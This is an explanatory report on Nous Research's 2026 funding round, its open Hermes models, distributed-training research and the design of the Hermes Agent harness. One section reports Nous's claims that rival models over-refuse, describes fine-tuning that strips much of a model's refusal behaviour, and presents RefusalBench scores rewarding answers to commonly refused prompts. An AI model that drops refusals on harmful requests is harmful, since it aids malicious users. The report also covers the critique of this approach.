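# Nous Research's $90 million funding round and the Hermes agent for businesses

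## What did Nous Research announce in October 2026?

Nous Research is an AI company that trains language models and publishes open-source software. It makes Hermes Agent, a free program that carries out tasks for its user, such as searching the web or writing code. In October 2026 the company announced that it had raised $90 million from investors to build Hermes for Businesses, a paid version of the agent.

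Chief executive Dillon Rolnick announced the funding round in a note on the company's website. The Wall Street Journal, which had the story first, reported that the deal valued Nous at $1.5 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to take its Hermes AI agent to businesses*, covered the note and the Journal's report on October 7 for the technology site The Next Web, and attributed the amount, the investors' names and the purpose of the money to Nous.

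### The agent, the models and the business offering

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that takes in text and produces the text that comes next. On its own, it can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can carry out a task in several steps.

Hermes Agent is what engineers call a harness, a program that surrounds a model and supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions. Nous Research also calls it a harness on its home page. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a list of customers who have not paid their invoices. The model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to open the folder of invoices. The harness opens the folder and adds what it finds to the text that the model receives next. The model may then request a search of the company's email for payment confirmations.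 The cycle repeats until the model outputs the finished list.

The harness can run on models from different suppliers. Nous Research's documentation, *Hermes Agent*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, so a company can use the agent without using a Hermes model. Nous also trains its own language models and sells them under the Hermes name, but its product list has separate entries for Hermes Agent and "the Hermes family of open models". The models came first. Nous released the agent in February 2026, so an article about "Hermes" from 2024 or 2025 is about the models. Hermes for Businesses, which the new money will pay for, is separate from both the agent and the models.

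Suppliers of models usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Agents use many tokens. A chatbot may answer a question in one pass through the model, while an agent may need dozens of passes for one task, and each pass typically resends the accumulated record of the work. Even if the agent is free, its owner therefore pays for tokens, or for hardware and electricity if they run a model on their own machines. Nous earns part of this spending through Nous Portal, its paid service for model access, tools and hosted agents.

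The program itself is free because Nous Research publishes it under the MIT licence, as the company states on its product page. The MIT licence is one of the most permissive open-source licences. It lets anyone read, use, change and sell the code, provided that copies keep the licence notice. A rival could therefore lawfully sell its own hosted version of Hermes Agent. The investors bought a share in a company that has no exclusive right to the program and hopes to charge for things around it. Under30CEO's *Open Source AI Agent Maker Nous Research Targets Business Users* (2026), an article for start-up founders, points out that the paid version has to be clearly better than the free one because the two compete.

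### Who invested, and for what

Start-ups tend to raise money in rounds, selling a batch of new shares each time. The first sizeable round is usually called the seed round, and later ones are lettered, starting with Series A. A Series B typically goes to a company that already has a product in use and wants to turn it into a larger business, a description that fits Nous reasonably well. The label "Series B" comes from press reports of the deal.

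Citing Rolnick's note, Dina names seven investors: the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft's venture fund M12, Samsung, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and the venture firms Robot Ventures, Union Square Ventures and Menlo Ventures. They are described as "among the investors", so there may be others. According to press reports, Robot Ventures led the round. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms that the others accept, and often invests the most. None of the October coverage cited here reports how the $90 million was divided among the investors.

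Some accounts add an eighth name, 1789 Capital, a firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Cadena 3's *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* (2026), a report by an Argentine broadcaster, includes the firm and credits its information to the technology news site TechCrunch. Under30CEO, which also worked from TechCrunch's October 7 report, omits the firm but gives only five names. Rolnick's note omits it too, but its list of seven names is open-ended. Most likely, TechCrunch reported 1789 Capital's involvement and the report is true. The evidence is still a second-hand press report, so the firm's involvement is less certain than that of the seven named by the company.

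Nvidia had a commercial interest in the agent before the round became public. Within months of the agent's release, Gore's post on Nvidia's blog, *Hermes Unlocks Self-Improving AI Agents*, recommended Nvidia's PCs and workstations as the ideal hardware for running Hermes Agent around the clock. The more people run agents on their own machines, the more such hardware Nvidia can sell. The post's praise for the agent's reliability therefore comes from a company that sells the equipment and now owns part of Nous, though that doesn't make the post wrong.

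Dina reports that the money will go into Hermes for Businesses. Nous promises that the product will let companies choose models by price and goal, keep their use of AI private and own the knowledge that builds up in the system. Cadena 3 describes customized agents that manage complex workflows. All of this was still planned in October, and the coverage describes it in the future tense. The *Nous Blog* describes the round far more broadly, as money "to create AI that serves the people", and its one-line summary of Rolnick's note does not mention business customers. Both descriptions can be true, but the narrower one is more useful for judging the deal because a buyer or an investor can check later whether the product exists and whether companies pay for it.

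Rolnick also writes in his note, "Somehow, $90 million is modest in modern fundraising." He has a point by the standards of 2026. Dina compares the round with one by Instinct, a maker of personal AI agents, which raised $1 billion, about eleven times as much, at a valuation of $10 billion.

### From "at least $75 million" to $90 million

TechCrunch had already reported on July 13, 2026, citing unnamed inside sources, that Nous was close to completing the round. The next day, *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026), from the cryptocurrency news site The Block, relayed TechCrunch's details. The round would raise at least $75 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, led by Robot Ventures, with Union Square Ventures and others taking part. The sources expected the money to go toward Hermes's products and business model.

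The October announcement matched nearly all of the July report. The final sum of $90 million is consistent with the earlier figure of "at least" $75 million, and Nous's published list of investors includes both Robot Ventures and Union Square Ventures. The valuation was also unchanged, which suggests that the parties had agreed on the price by July and were still deciding how much to sell and to whom. Nvidia, Samsung and M12 may have supplied the extra $15 million or more, but this is a guess because The Block did not name the other investors, and they could have been involved from the start.

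A valuation is the price of one share in the round multiplied by the number of shares in the company, which assumes that every share is worth what the newest investors paid for theirs. Dina does not say whether the $1.5 billion includes the new money. If it does (a post-money valuation), the new investors bought 90/1,500 of the company, or 6 percent. If it does not (pre-money), they bought 90/1,590, or about 5.7 percent. Either way, the sale of roughly one-seventeenth of the company set the price for all of it. New investors also commonly receive shares with extra rights, such as being repaid first if the company is sold for less than they hoped. In that case, the older shares are worth somewhat less than the price paid in the round.

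The $1.5 billion valuation comes from TechCrunch in July and the Journal in October, and Dina states that Nous itself gave no figure. The Argentine outlet Cadena 3 writes that the company "confirmed" the valuation, which seems to conflict with Dina's account, but it may simply mean that the October deal confirmed TechCrunch's July report. The matching reports are decent evidence for the figure, though weaker if both newsrooms spoke to the same insiders. The figure is probably right, but it is still a press report, and it reflects the price a few investors agreed to pay rather than what Nous earns.

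In April 2025, Fortune's *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (Schwartz, 2025) reported that Nous had raised money at a "$1 billion token valuation". These tokens are units of a cryptocurrency, not the units of text that suppliers use to bill for models. The $1 billion was a value put on tokens that Nous planned to issue but that did not yet exist, so it is not comparable with the newer figure. The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round for decentralized AI project* attributes the number to Tommy Shaughnessy of Delphi Ventures, a firm that had already invested in Nous.

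A crypto token does not have to carry any ownership of the company that issues it, so the total value of a company's tokens can differ widely from the total value of its shares on the same day. When The Block called $1.5 billion "a sharp step up" in July 2026, it was comparing a valuation based on shares with one based on tokens. Nous may well have become more valuable between the two rounds, but comparing the two figures does not establish that its value rose by half, or by any other amount.

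### How much Nous has raised in all

Cadena 3 and Under30CEO, both drawing on TechCrunch, put Nous Research's total funding at $158 million. The individual rounds add up to slightly more. The Block reported the earlier rounds in April 2025, based partly on a statement it had received.

| Round | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seed round, announced January 2024 | $5.2 million | The Block |
| Further seed money, including a June 2024 round | $15 million | The Block |
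| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | The Block |
| Series B, October 2026 | $90 million | Dina, from Nous |
| Sum | $160.2 million | |

The gap is about $2 million, or a little over 1 percent. A total of $158 million implies that Nous had raised $68 million before the latest round, but the table gives $70.2 million, and The Block wrote "around $70 million" in July 2026. Rounding in one of the earlier amounts could explain the difference. The Block also mentions a grant of unstated size from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, but counting it would widen the gap. "About $160 million" is a safe figure for the total, and the difference doesn't affect the assessment of the company. The total covers money received since 2024, some of which Nous has presumably spent.

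The October round makes up more than half of that total. Paradigm, a venture firm that specializes in cryptocurrency, had supplied almost all of the Series A. Dina does not list it among the seven investors in the October round, though it may have taken part without being mentioned. The round brought in chipmakers and a Microsoft fund, which have more obvious reasons to care about selling agents to companies than about a planned cryptocurrency.

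A separate $17 million round does not belong in the table because it went to Nous, a company with a similar name and its own AI agent but no part in Hermes. Dina (2026) reported the round on October 26, 2026, in *Nous raises $17M to expand its household AI agent beyond the UK*. Heartcore Capital and Mosaic Ventures backed it. Greg Marsh founded the London start-up in 2021, and its agent switches British households to cheaper energy, insurance and broadband deals.

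## How did a maker of open language models come to sell an agent?

Nous Research began as a volunteer project. Co-founder Karan Malhotra told Schwartz that in 2022 its members met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter and tinkered with language models that other companies had released. The group became a company in 2023. The Block names four founders: Malhotra, Jeffrey Quesnelle, Shivani Mitra and a developer known as Teknium. Until early 2026 Nous was known mainly for its free Hermes language models, and its investors were mostly backing a way to train such models over the internet.

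### Fine-tuning other companies' models

Developers build a language model in two stages, the first much more expensive than the second. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after every batch. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. Few organisations can afford to pre-train a strong model, but Meta let anyone download the parameters of its Llama models, so a small group could skip pre-training.

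The earliest Hermes model on Nous Research's release list is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Others are based on models from the French company Mistral. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) wrote that these early models had an excellent reputation and often ranked high on leaderboards. By April 2025, Hermes 3 had more than 50 million downloads, according to an investor in Nous quoted by The Block. Downloads include repeat and automated copies, so the number of users was probably far smaller.

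Hermes 4 followed in August 2025, in versions with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two larger ones started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest from Qwen3, a Chinese model. According to *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025), other language models wrote most of the roughly 5 million training examples. A program would take a passage from the web, have a model turn it into another kind of text (an encyclopedia article might become a rap song), and have a model write a task about it and an answer to that task. A different model graded the answer, and the program discarded examples that kept failing. Training the largest version took 71,616 chip-hours, or a little over two weeks if all 192 Nvidia chips ran at once.

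Part of this training prepared the model to work as an agent. The model had to write tool requests in a fixed format, and a program gave it credit only if every field matched the reference answer. A harness such as Hermes Agent depends on such requests.

Hermes 4 was a good open model but not the best. Teknium and colleagues compared the 405-billion-parameter version with DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, on 18 tests, and R1 scored higher on 15 of them. Hermes 4 led on the other three, including a test of how rarely a model refuses requests.

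### A model that follows its user

Most large developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making weapons. Nous has long objected to how far they take this. It calls Hermes 4 "neutrally-aligned", which in practice means that the user's instructions should determine the model's behavior more than the developer's values do, and its forum announcement described the models as "unencumbered by censorship". Teknium and colleagues complain of "policy rigidity" in rival models, which often added disclaimers or softened their answers even when a prompt was plainly fictional, while Hermes 4 more often played the part.

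To measure the difference, Nous built its own test, RefusalBench. Its staff identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, then judged whether each answer was a refusal. In 29 categories a model earned credit for answering. In the other three, which concern harm to minors, human trafficking and exploitation, and suicide or self-harm, it earned credit for refusing. Teknium and colleagues published these scores, each the average of five runs:

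| Model | Developer | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | Nous Research | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | Nous Research | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 17.0 |
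| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 4.8 |

"With reasoning" means that the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Llama 3.1 is the most informative comparison because Hermes 4 405B descends from the same family. Hermes 4 405B scored more than twice as high, so fine-tuning can evidently undo much of a model's tendency to refuse. Some of that tendency remained, since the model still received no credit for over 40 percent of the prompts. The 14-billion-parameter version scored higher, at 74.3.

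The ranking favours Nous to some extent by design. Nous chose categories that leading models tend to refuse, so those models were almost certain to score low. The test also does not measure whether an answer was correct or would have helped anyone do harm. A low refusal rate does not make a model good at following instructions either. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit requirements about the form of its answer, Hermes 4 405B scored 81.5 with reasoning, while the four comparable open models scored between 90.0 and 91.6. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are too old to guide a buyer in late 2026.

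The safety objection is that a model that seldom refuses its user will also seldom refuse a user who means harm. Open models make this worse because the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy or see how people use it. Nous's public answer is mostly about who should control AI. *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* argues that a few corporations and "oligarchs" should not control the most advanced AI, and that open development makes the technology more accountable and therefore safer. The three reversed categories in RefusalBench also imply that Nous accepts some limits.

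This defence addresses the worry about who controls AI better than the worry about misuse. A stronger one would have been that Hermes 4 added little danger in 2025, when anyone could already download a more capable open model and fine-tune it in the same way. That argument weakens as open models improve. The dispute matters less to a company considering Hermes Agent than the shared name suggests, because the agent can run on other developers' models, which have their own refusal behaviour.

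### Longer texts and cheaper training

Nous also researched how to train models, and some of this research had more influence than Hermes did. Schwartz reports that Meta and DeepSeek cited Nous's papers on extending the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The best-known method from this work is YaRN, which Nous researchers and outside colleagues published in 2023.

Many models track the position of each token with something like a set of clock hands turning at different speeds. The fast hands tell neighbouring tokens apart, and the slow ones separate tokens that are far apart. In a text longer than any in training, the slow hands reach angles the model has never encountered, and its output becomes incoherent. An earlier fix slowed all the hands by the same factor, which kept the angles familiar but made neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish. YaRN slows the slow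 hands and leaves the fastest alone, since those have already been through every angle many times. A short round of extra training is then enough for the model to handle longer texts, and it takes much less computation than training on long texts from the start.

The second line of research concerned where training happens. Developers normally train a large model on chips in one building. Each chip typically processes a different batch of text and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change it. The chips must combine their gradients before the next step. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) puts this traffic at about 2,400 megabytes per chip per step for a model with 1.18 billion parameters. Sending that much over a 100-megabit internet connection would take more than three minutes, and the paper's training run had about 24,000 steps.

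With DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum Optimization, each chip sends only a small part of what it has learned:

1. Each chip keeps its own momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, instead of sharing every gradient.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of up to 4,096 numbers and rewrites each block as a mixture of wave patterns. JPEG image files rely on the same mathematics.
3. It sends only the few strongest patterns from each block.
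4. It subtracts some or all of what it sent from its own momentum. Whatever it did not send stays there and builds up until it is strong enough to go out in a later step.

Peng and colleagues found that without the last step, the chips kept sending the same patterns and the model learned less well. The full method cut traffic for a 320-million-parameter model from 637 to 7.5 megabytes per step, a factor of 85, with no loss of accuracy on three standard tests. For the larger model, they reported slightly better scores than the usual method while sending 55 megabytes per step, which the same 100-megabit connection could send in under five seconds.

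Nous built a larger system, DisTrO, on this algorithm. VentureBeat's *This could change everything* quotes Nous's early report of 1,000 to 3,000 times less traffic in pre-training, and up to 10,000 times less in fine-tuning, after tests on 32 chips. The most aggressive setting in the DeMo paper cuts traffic by a factor of about 700. The basic idea therefore has good published support, but the largest figures come from Nous's own account. *DeToNATION* (2025), a paper that extends the method, notes that DeMo did not support splitting one model's parameters and training data structures across several chips, which developers need to do when a model is too big for one.

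In December 2024 Nous tried DisTrO on a 15-billion-parameter model. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* lists Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster as the hardware suppliers. By Nous Research's account, the run passed 11,000 steps, new machines joined midway, and failures of individual machines did no damage. The run did test training across separate data centres, but all five partners ran professional equipment, so it did not yet test the vision Nous was promoting, in which people around the world lend their idle home computers.

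### Crypto money and a token that has not appeared

Nous's training network, Psyche, is meant to coordinate volunteers' computers and give their owners a reason to take part. It uses the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, to track the state of a training run, while the bulky training data travels directly between machines. Malhotra told Schwartz that crypto payments would make lending a computer a transaction rather than a donation, and that the blockchain would help guard against participants who send back bad data to spoil a model. Schwartz noted that it was still unclear whether Nous could fully prevent such sabotage and stay as efficient as a single data centre.

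This plan is why so many cryptocurrency investors backed a language-model company. Distributed Global and OSS Capital led the first seed round, and later seed investors included Delphi Ventures, North Island Ventures and Raj Gokal, a co-founder of Solana. When Paradigm led the Series A in April 2025, Nous had about 20 staff and planned to spend much of the money on computing power.

That round valued Nous's tokens at $1 billion, although Malhotra told Schwartz that the company had not decided whether to pay participants in its own token or in Solana's existing one. Such valuations are usually calculated by multiplying a price per token by the number of tokens a project plans to issue. Nous does not appear to have launched a token since.

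Nous opened a test version of Psyche in spring 2025, with computing power from screened suppliers, and used it to pre-train a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous called this the largest distributed pre-training run ever and announced that it would move on to several runs aimed at more useful models. One of those runs produced Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter model trained from a base model by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

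*Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that Nous Research trained the model twice, once conventionally and once on Psyche, using 24 groups of machines in different data centres. The Psyche version did better on a set of tests, and communication time did not slow the training. Nous published both versions, so outsiders can check the comparison. It also reported that Hermes 4.3 nearly matched the 70-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 at half the size and beat all popular models on RefusalBench. The comparison between the two training runs is the best evidence that Psyche works for fine-tuning a mid-sized model, but a single pair of runs cannot show that training on Psyche generally produces better models.

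Nous Research has since given Psyche less publicity. In May 2026, the latest post about it on the company's forum, *Updates & Announcements*, was from October 2025. Nous Research kept it on a product list in August 2026, but the text of the November home page leads with Hermes Agent and does not mention Psyche. Nous has not announced that it is closing the network. Most likely the network still exists but is no longer what the company hopes to make money from.

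### The turn to an agent

Nous released Hermes Agent on February 25, 2026. A week later Dillon Rolnick, then chief operating officer, explained why in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Nous Research launches Hermes agent and hackathon* (2026). The first reason was cost. He said Anthropic's Claude was "extraordinarily capable", but many people who would happily pay a couple of dollars a day for an agent would not pay $100. Nous thought it could serve them with cheaper open models.

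Rolnick's other reason was that an agent would help Nous make better models. A company that fine-tunes models has to guess which skills matter to users, but if people give an agent real work, it can learn where models fall short and train the next ones accordingly. At launch, Nous was already advertising tools for running thousands of agent tasks in parallel and exporting the records in a format suited to fine-tuning. Nous presents export on the launch page as a feature for whoever runs the agent, which is different from Nous automatically collecting its users' work.

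Nous probably had a commercial reason too, although Rolnick did not give it in that interview. Free models are hard to make money from because any hosting firm can download them and sell access. Nous had opened Nous Portal by March 2025 to sell access itself, and an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot. Even so, Nous launched the agent without a detailed business plan. Rolnick called it "a gift to the community", and Nous ran a hackathon, a programming contest, partly to find out what people would use it for. Asked what a newcomer should try first, he suggested whichever disliked task took up most of their time. The agent already had an open-source rival at launch, OpenClaw, and Nous's launch page offered skills from ClawHub, a library associated with it.

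Nous's leadership changed as the agent became its main focus. The Block identified Quesnelle as chief executive in April 2025, although Nous's own announcement of Psyche had called him chief technology officer. TBPN Digest still listed Rolnick as chief operating officer on March 4, 2026, and by the October funding announcement he was chief executive. If those titles are right, he became chief executive in the seven months between. Nous does not seem to have explained the change publicly. It would make sense for a company starting to sell to businesses to promote its head of operations over a researcher, but that is a guess, and Quesnelle may have had his own reasons for stepping aside.

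## How does Hermes Agent work?

Hermes Agent connects a language model to chat apps, files and other software, and saves notes for use in later tasks. The latest stable version, v0.23.4, came out on November 23, 2026. According to Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026), it included about 229 contributions merged since the previous version. Nous's documentation sometimes lags behind the releases, and its pages disagree on some details. The basic design has changed little, and it still matches the layers that gyliu513 (2026) described in April in an independent walkthrough for engineers.

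Suppose a sales manager at a small wholesaler asks the agent in Slack for last week's sales by region.

### From a chat message to a prompt

Her message first reaches the gateway, a background process on the company's computer or server. Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* lists about 20 services the gateway can connect to, including Slack, Microsoft Teams, WhatsApp and email. An adapter for Slack converts the message into a common format, so the rest of the program can treat it like a message from any other service. According to Nous Research's *Architecture*, the gateway then checks that the sender has permission to use the agent, finds the stored conversation (the session) that the message belongs to, and starts the agent with that history. The answer returns to Slack through the same adapter.

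Until recently, the desktop app, the terminal and the chat services could each run a separate copy of the agent on the same conversation, and messages sometimes appeared twice or went missing. According to *Release History*, an unofficial summary of Nous's release notes, v0.23.0 fixed this by having one gateway per machine handle every session.

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send it everything it needs each time. The standing part of this text is the system prompt. According to Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, the harness builds it in this order:

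1. The agent's identity and general guidance on using tools. The identity comes from a file named SOUL.md, which the user can edit. Without that file, the harness inserts a default text that asks, among other things, for one-line answers to one-line questions.
2. Instructions for the current project, from a file such as AGENTS.md in the folder where the agent is working.
3. A list of available skills, the agent's saved notes, and details such as the time and the name of the model.

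The harness also adds a hint about the chat service, because Slack and a terminal display text differently. A company that already uses other agents may have several project files, because products use different names for the file. Hermes recognises four kinds but loads only the first kind it finds in a fixed order of priority. If a folder contains both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, the rules in CLAUDE.md do not reach the model.

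The order of the prompt also affects its cost. Suppliers commonly give a large discount on the beginning of a prompt if it matches the beginning of one they processed shortly before. Hermes therefore builds the system prompt once per session and then avoids changing it. Edits to SOUL.md or AGENTS.md don't affect a running session, so Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* advises restarting it.

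### The agent loop

Once the prompt is ready, the harness starts the loop by sending the model the conversation, including the manager's new message, and descriptions of the available tools. According to Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals*, the harness then runs each tool the model requests and returns the result, until the model outputs an ordinary answer. The harness then saves the conversation and passes the answer on.

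For the sales report, the model might list the files in the sales folder, open last week's file, and then run a short program that adds up the orders. If a tool fails, the model receives the error message as text and can try something else. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer, even if the answer is wrong.

By mid-2026 Hermes had more than 70 built-in tools for tasks such as editing files, searching the web and operating a browser. It can also use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. If the model calls several tools at once, for example to read four files, the harness can run them in parallel and return the results in the order of the calls. The user can interrupt at any point, even while the model is producing text.

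To keep a task from running indefinitely, the harness allows a fixed number of steps. Near the end, it adds a warning to the conversation so that the model can wrap up. The model's context window is also limited, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the middle with a summary and keeps the most recent part. The summary loses detail, so the model may no longer have an exception the manager mentioned two hours ago, although the original messages stay in the session database.

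### Where the commands run

Many tools do something narrow, such as reading one file. The terminal tool is different because it runs whatever command the model writes. Whoever sets up Hermes chooses where those commands run:

- **Local machine:** directly on the computer that hosts Hermes, with the permissions of the account that started it.
- **Docker:** in a container on that computer, an isolated environment that has access only to the folders someone has shared with it.
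- **Singularity:** in another kind of container, common on university computing clusters.
- **SSH:** on a different computer, over an encrypted connection.
- **Modal or Daytona:** in a sandbox that a cloud company rents out. Such a sandbox hibernates when idle and wakes on demand, so by Nous Research's account it costs almost nothing between sessions.

Nous's pages list five, six or seven of these options, and the longest list adds a service called Vercel Sandbox. The Nous Research product page lists five, including the local machine, under the heading "Isolated Sandboxing", which is misleading because a command that runs directly on the local machine is not in a sandbox. Running commands over SSH protects the computer that hosts Hermes, but not the remote computer where they run.

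The model operates the browser by writing Python code that runs on the user's machine, so Nous Research offers the browser only in sessions that also have the terminal. For the sales report, a Docker container with access to only the sales folder would be enough.

### Memory and past conversations

Hermes stores information between sessions in several places, which differ mainly in how much they hold and when the model receives it.

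| Place | Contents | Limit | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMORY.md | Notes on projects, software and conventions | 2,200 characters, about 800 tokens | At the start of every session |
| USER.md | The user's role, preferences and habits | 1,375 characters, about 500 tokens | At the start of every session |
| Skills | Procedures for recurring tasks | Warning above roughly 24,000 characters per main file | Names and descriptions at the start, full text on request |
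| Session database | Past conversations | None | Only when the model searches it |

The first two files are the core of Hermes's persistent memory and together hold about 600 words of English. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, MEMORY.md typically has room for 8 to 15 entries and USER.md for 5 to 10. The limits keep the system prompt short, which matters because the model receives both files on every pass, even when they are irrelevant to the task.

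The model changes these files through a memory tool, which can add an entry, replace part of one or remove one. Nous removed an earlier option to replace a whole entry because models tended to use it to change a single phrase, which deleted the other facts in the entry. When a file is full, the tool returns an error and the current entries, and the model has to decide which entries to shorten or delete before it can save the new fact.

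The agent saves new notes to disk immediately, but the system prompt does not change until the next session. This can be confusing in Slack, where a conversation counts as one session until someone resets it, even if the computer restarts. A chat may run for weeks without loading the notes the agent saved in that time, and it costs more as it gets longer. Nous Research advises users to type "/new" when they finish a task or change the subject.

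A model may also write "I'll remember that" without using the memory tool, and so save nothing. This is common in small models, roughly those with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They can still read existing notes well, so Nous suggests setting up the agent with a stronger model and then switching to a smaller one.

Hermes also saves notes without being asked. From time to time, after the agent has answered, the harness starts a second copy of it in the background to review the conversation for anything worth keeping. This review can add notes and write or revise skills. By default, it adds notes without approval, but its changes to existing notes need the user's approval. A company can require approval for all changes. The review normally uses the same model as the conversation. Nous Research reports that, in tests, a cheaper model saved the same notes and nearly the same skills at a third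 to a fifth of the cost.

The model can search past sessions for anything that does not fit in the two files. The search runs in an ordinary database on the same machine, takes about 20 milliseconds and returns the original messages, not summaries. Nous calls it free because the search does not use a model, but the messages it finds still add tokens to the conversation. It matches words rather than meanings, so a search for "revenue" could miss last month's discussion about "turnover", and the model would have to try another word.

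### Skills

Hermes stores short facts in memory and procedures in skills. Its standing instructions tell the model to put anything it learns about a particular task in a skill and to reserve memory for facts that matter in every session. For example, the location of the sales files belongs in a skill and the manager's time zone in memory.

Nous Research's *Skills System* defines a skill as a folder with a text file named SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description. The rest of the file usually covers when to use the skill, the steps, known pitfalls and how to check the result. The folder can also contain longer reference documents, templates and small programs. Hermes comes with about 90 skills, and users can install others from public collections or write their own. Because the format is an open standard, other agents can use the same files.

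Loading every skill into every prompt would take far too many tokens, so the harness loads them in stages. At first the model receives only a list of names and descriptions, which takes about 3,000 tokens, and an instruction to check it before replying. If a skill clearly matches the task, the model requests the full text and can then open a reference document if necessary. A good procedure with a vague description may never get used, because the model chooses from the names and descriptions alone. Users can avoid this problem by typing the skill's name as a command.

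The agent has standing instructions to save a skill when it works out a procedure with several steps, finds a way around errors or is corrected. A user can also ask for one directly, for instance by pointing the agent to a manual. Nous Research wants skills to contain "lessons, not logs". An instruction such as "Deduct refunds before adding up sales, because the export lists them as positive amounts" is useful next time, while an account of what went wrong on a particular Monday mostly wastes tokens. When a procedure changes, the agent normally rewrites only the affected passage.

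The background review can revise any skill, including one that an employee wrote by hand. Hermes logs each change, and users can undo a single edit. A company that would rather check changes first can turn on approval for skills too. None of this shows whether the skills an agent writes for itself improve its work.

Without cleanup, the list would fill with skills that nobody needs. Nous Research's *Curator* describes a maintenance program that runs about once a week when the agent is idle. It marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30. (A leftover line on the same page gives these limits as 30 and 90 days.) The program can also use a model to merge overlapping skills, but this is off by default because one pass takes 50 to 100 calls to the model.

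These limits suit daily and weekly work better than rare tasks. The curator would archive a skill for a quarterly report between reports, and the model would no longer find it in the list. The user can restore an archived skill, or prevent archiving by pinning the skill or attaching it to a scheduled job. By default, the curator handles only skills that the background review created, not those that the agent wrote during a conversation with the user. Still, the claim on Nous Research's product page that the agent "never forgets how it solved a problem" is too strong.

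### Schedules, subagents and scripts

The manager could also ask the agent to send the report every Monday at eight. Hermes would save this as a scheduled job, or cron job, with a prompt, a time and a place to deliver the result. When the job is due, the gateway starts a fresh agent, loads any skills attached to the job and runs the prompt. The scheduler is part of the gateway, so if the gateway runs on a laptop that is asleep on Monday morning, the report will not be sent on time.

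At first, each run of a scheduled job started with no record of the previous ones. NewReleases' *github NousResearch/hermes-agent v2026.8.19* (2026) announced persistent memory for these jobs, and a release later in August added notepads that last from run to run. A job can now keep last week's total and compare it with the new one. For simple checks, such as sending an alert when a disk is nearly full, a job can run an ordinary script instead of a model and use no tokens.

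For larger tasks, the model can start subagents, which are separate agents that each work on one part. Nous Research describes them as isolated, meaning that each has its own conversation and terminal. If the manager wants to know why sales fell in four regions, four subagents could investigate at the same time without filling up the main conversation with the documents they read. But subagents do not load SOUL.md or the project's instruction file, so the main agent has to pass on any rule that matters. They also share the main agent's budget of steps, so starting more of them does not increase the total. Since August 2026, users have been able to redirect or stop a subagent while it works.

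Scripts also save tokens, by returning only the final output of several tool calls to the model. Normally, each tool result goes back to the model. With code execution, the model instead writes a Python program that calls the tools. As an invented example, suppose the starting prompt has 15,000 tokens and the sales data are in ten files of 2,000 tokens each. The totals ignore the small amount of text in the model's own requests.

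- If the model opens the files one at a time, it needs 11 passes. It receives 15,000 tokens on the first and 35,000 on the last, or 275,000 in total.
- If it requests all ten files at once, it needs two passes and receives 50,000 tokens.
- If it writes a script that reads the files and returns a 200-token table, it also needs two passes but receives only about 30,000 tokens.

The script is also likely to add up the figures more reliably than a language model. But the model never receives the raw data, so it may miss an oddity, such as a duplicated order, that it would have detected in the files.

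### Switching models, and what "learning" changes

Hermes keeps the choice of model separate from everything else. For each call, it looks up the supplier's address, the access key and the format the supplier expects. It supports three formats, one of which many suppliers share, so most new models need little extra work. A user can switch models mid-conversation by typing "/model". The new model then processes the whole conversation without the discount for repeated text, so switching often costs more.

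Hermes can also switch automatically to another supplier if one is down, or to a second access key if the first has reached its usage limit. A company can set a preference for low cost, speed or quality through Nous Portal or OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models. Companies can also use a cheap model for side jobs such as the background review, or run everything on their own hardware with an open model.

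The model still matters a great deal. For example, the harness adds an instruction for OpenAI's models to use tools rather than describe what they would do. A user who switches to a weaker model keeps all the skills and notes but may get worse results from them.

The notes survive a switch because they are text files on the company's machine. The memory and skill system changes the text that the model receives. It does not change the model's parameters, also called weights, as training would. After a year of use, the model is therefore the same unless the supplier has updated it or the company has picked another. Nous Research advertises "a closed learning loop" and calls skills "procedural memory", phrases that could wrongly suggest that the model itself improves with use.

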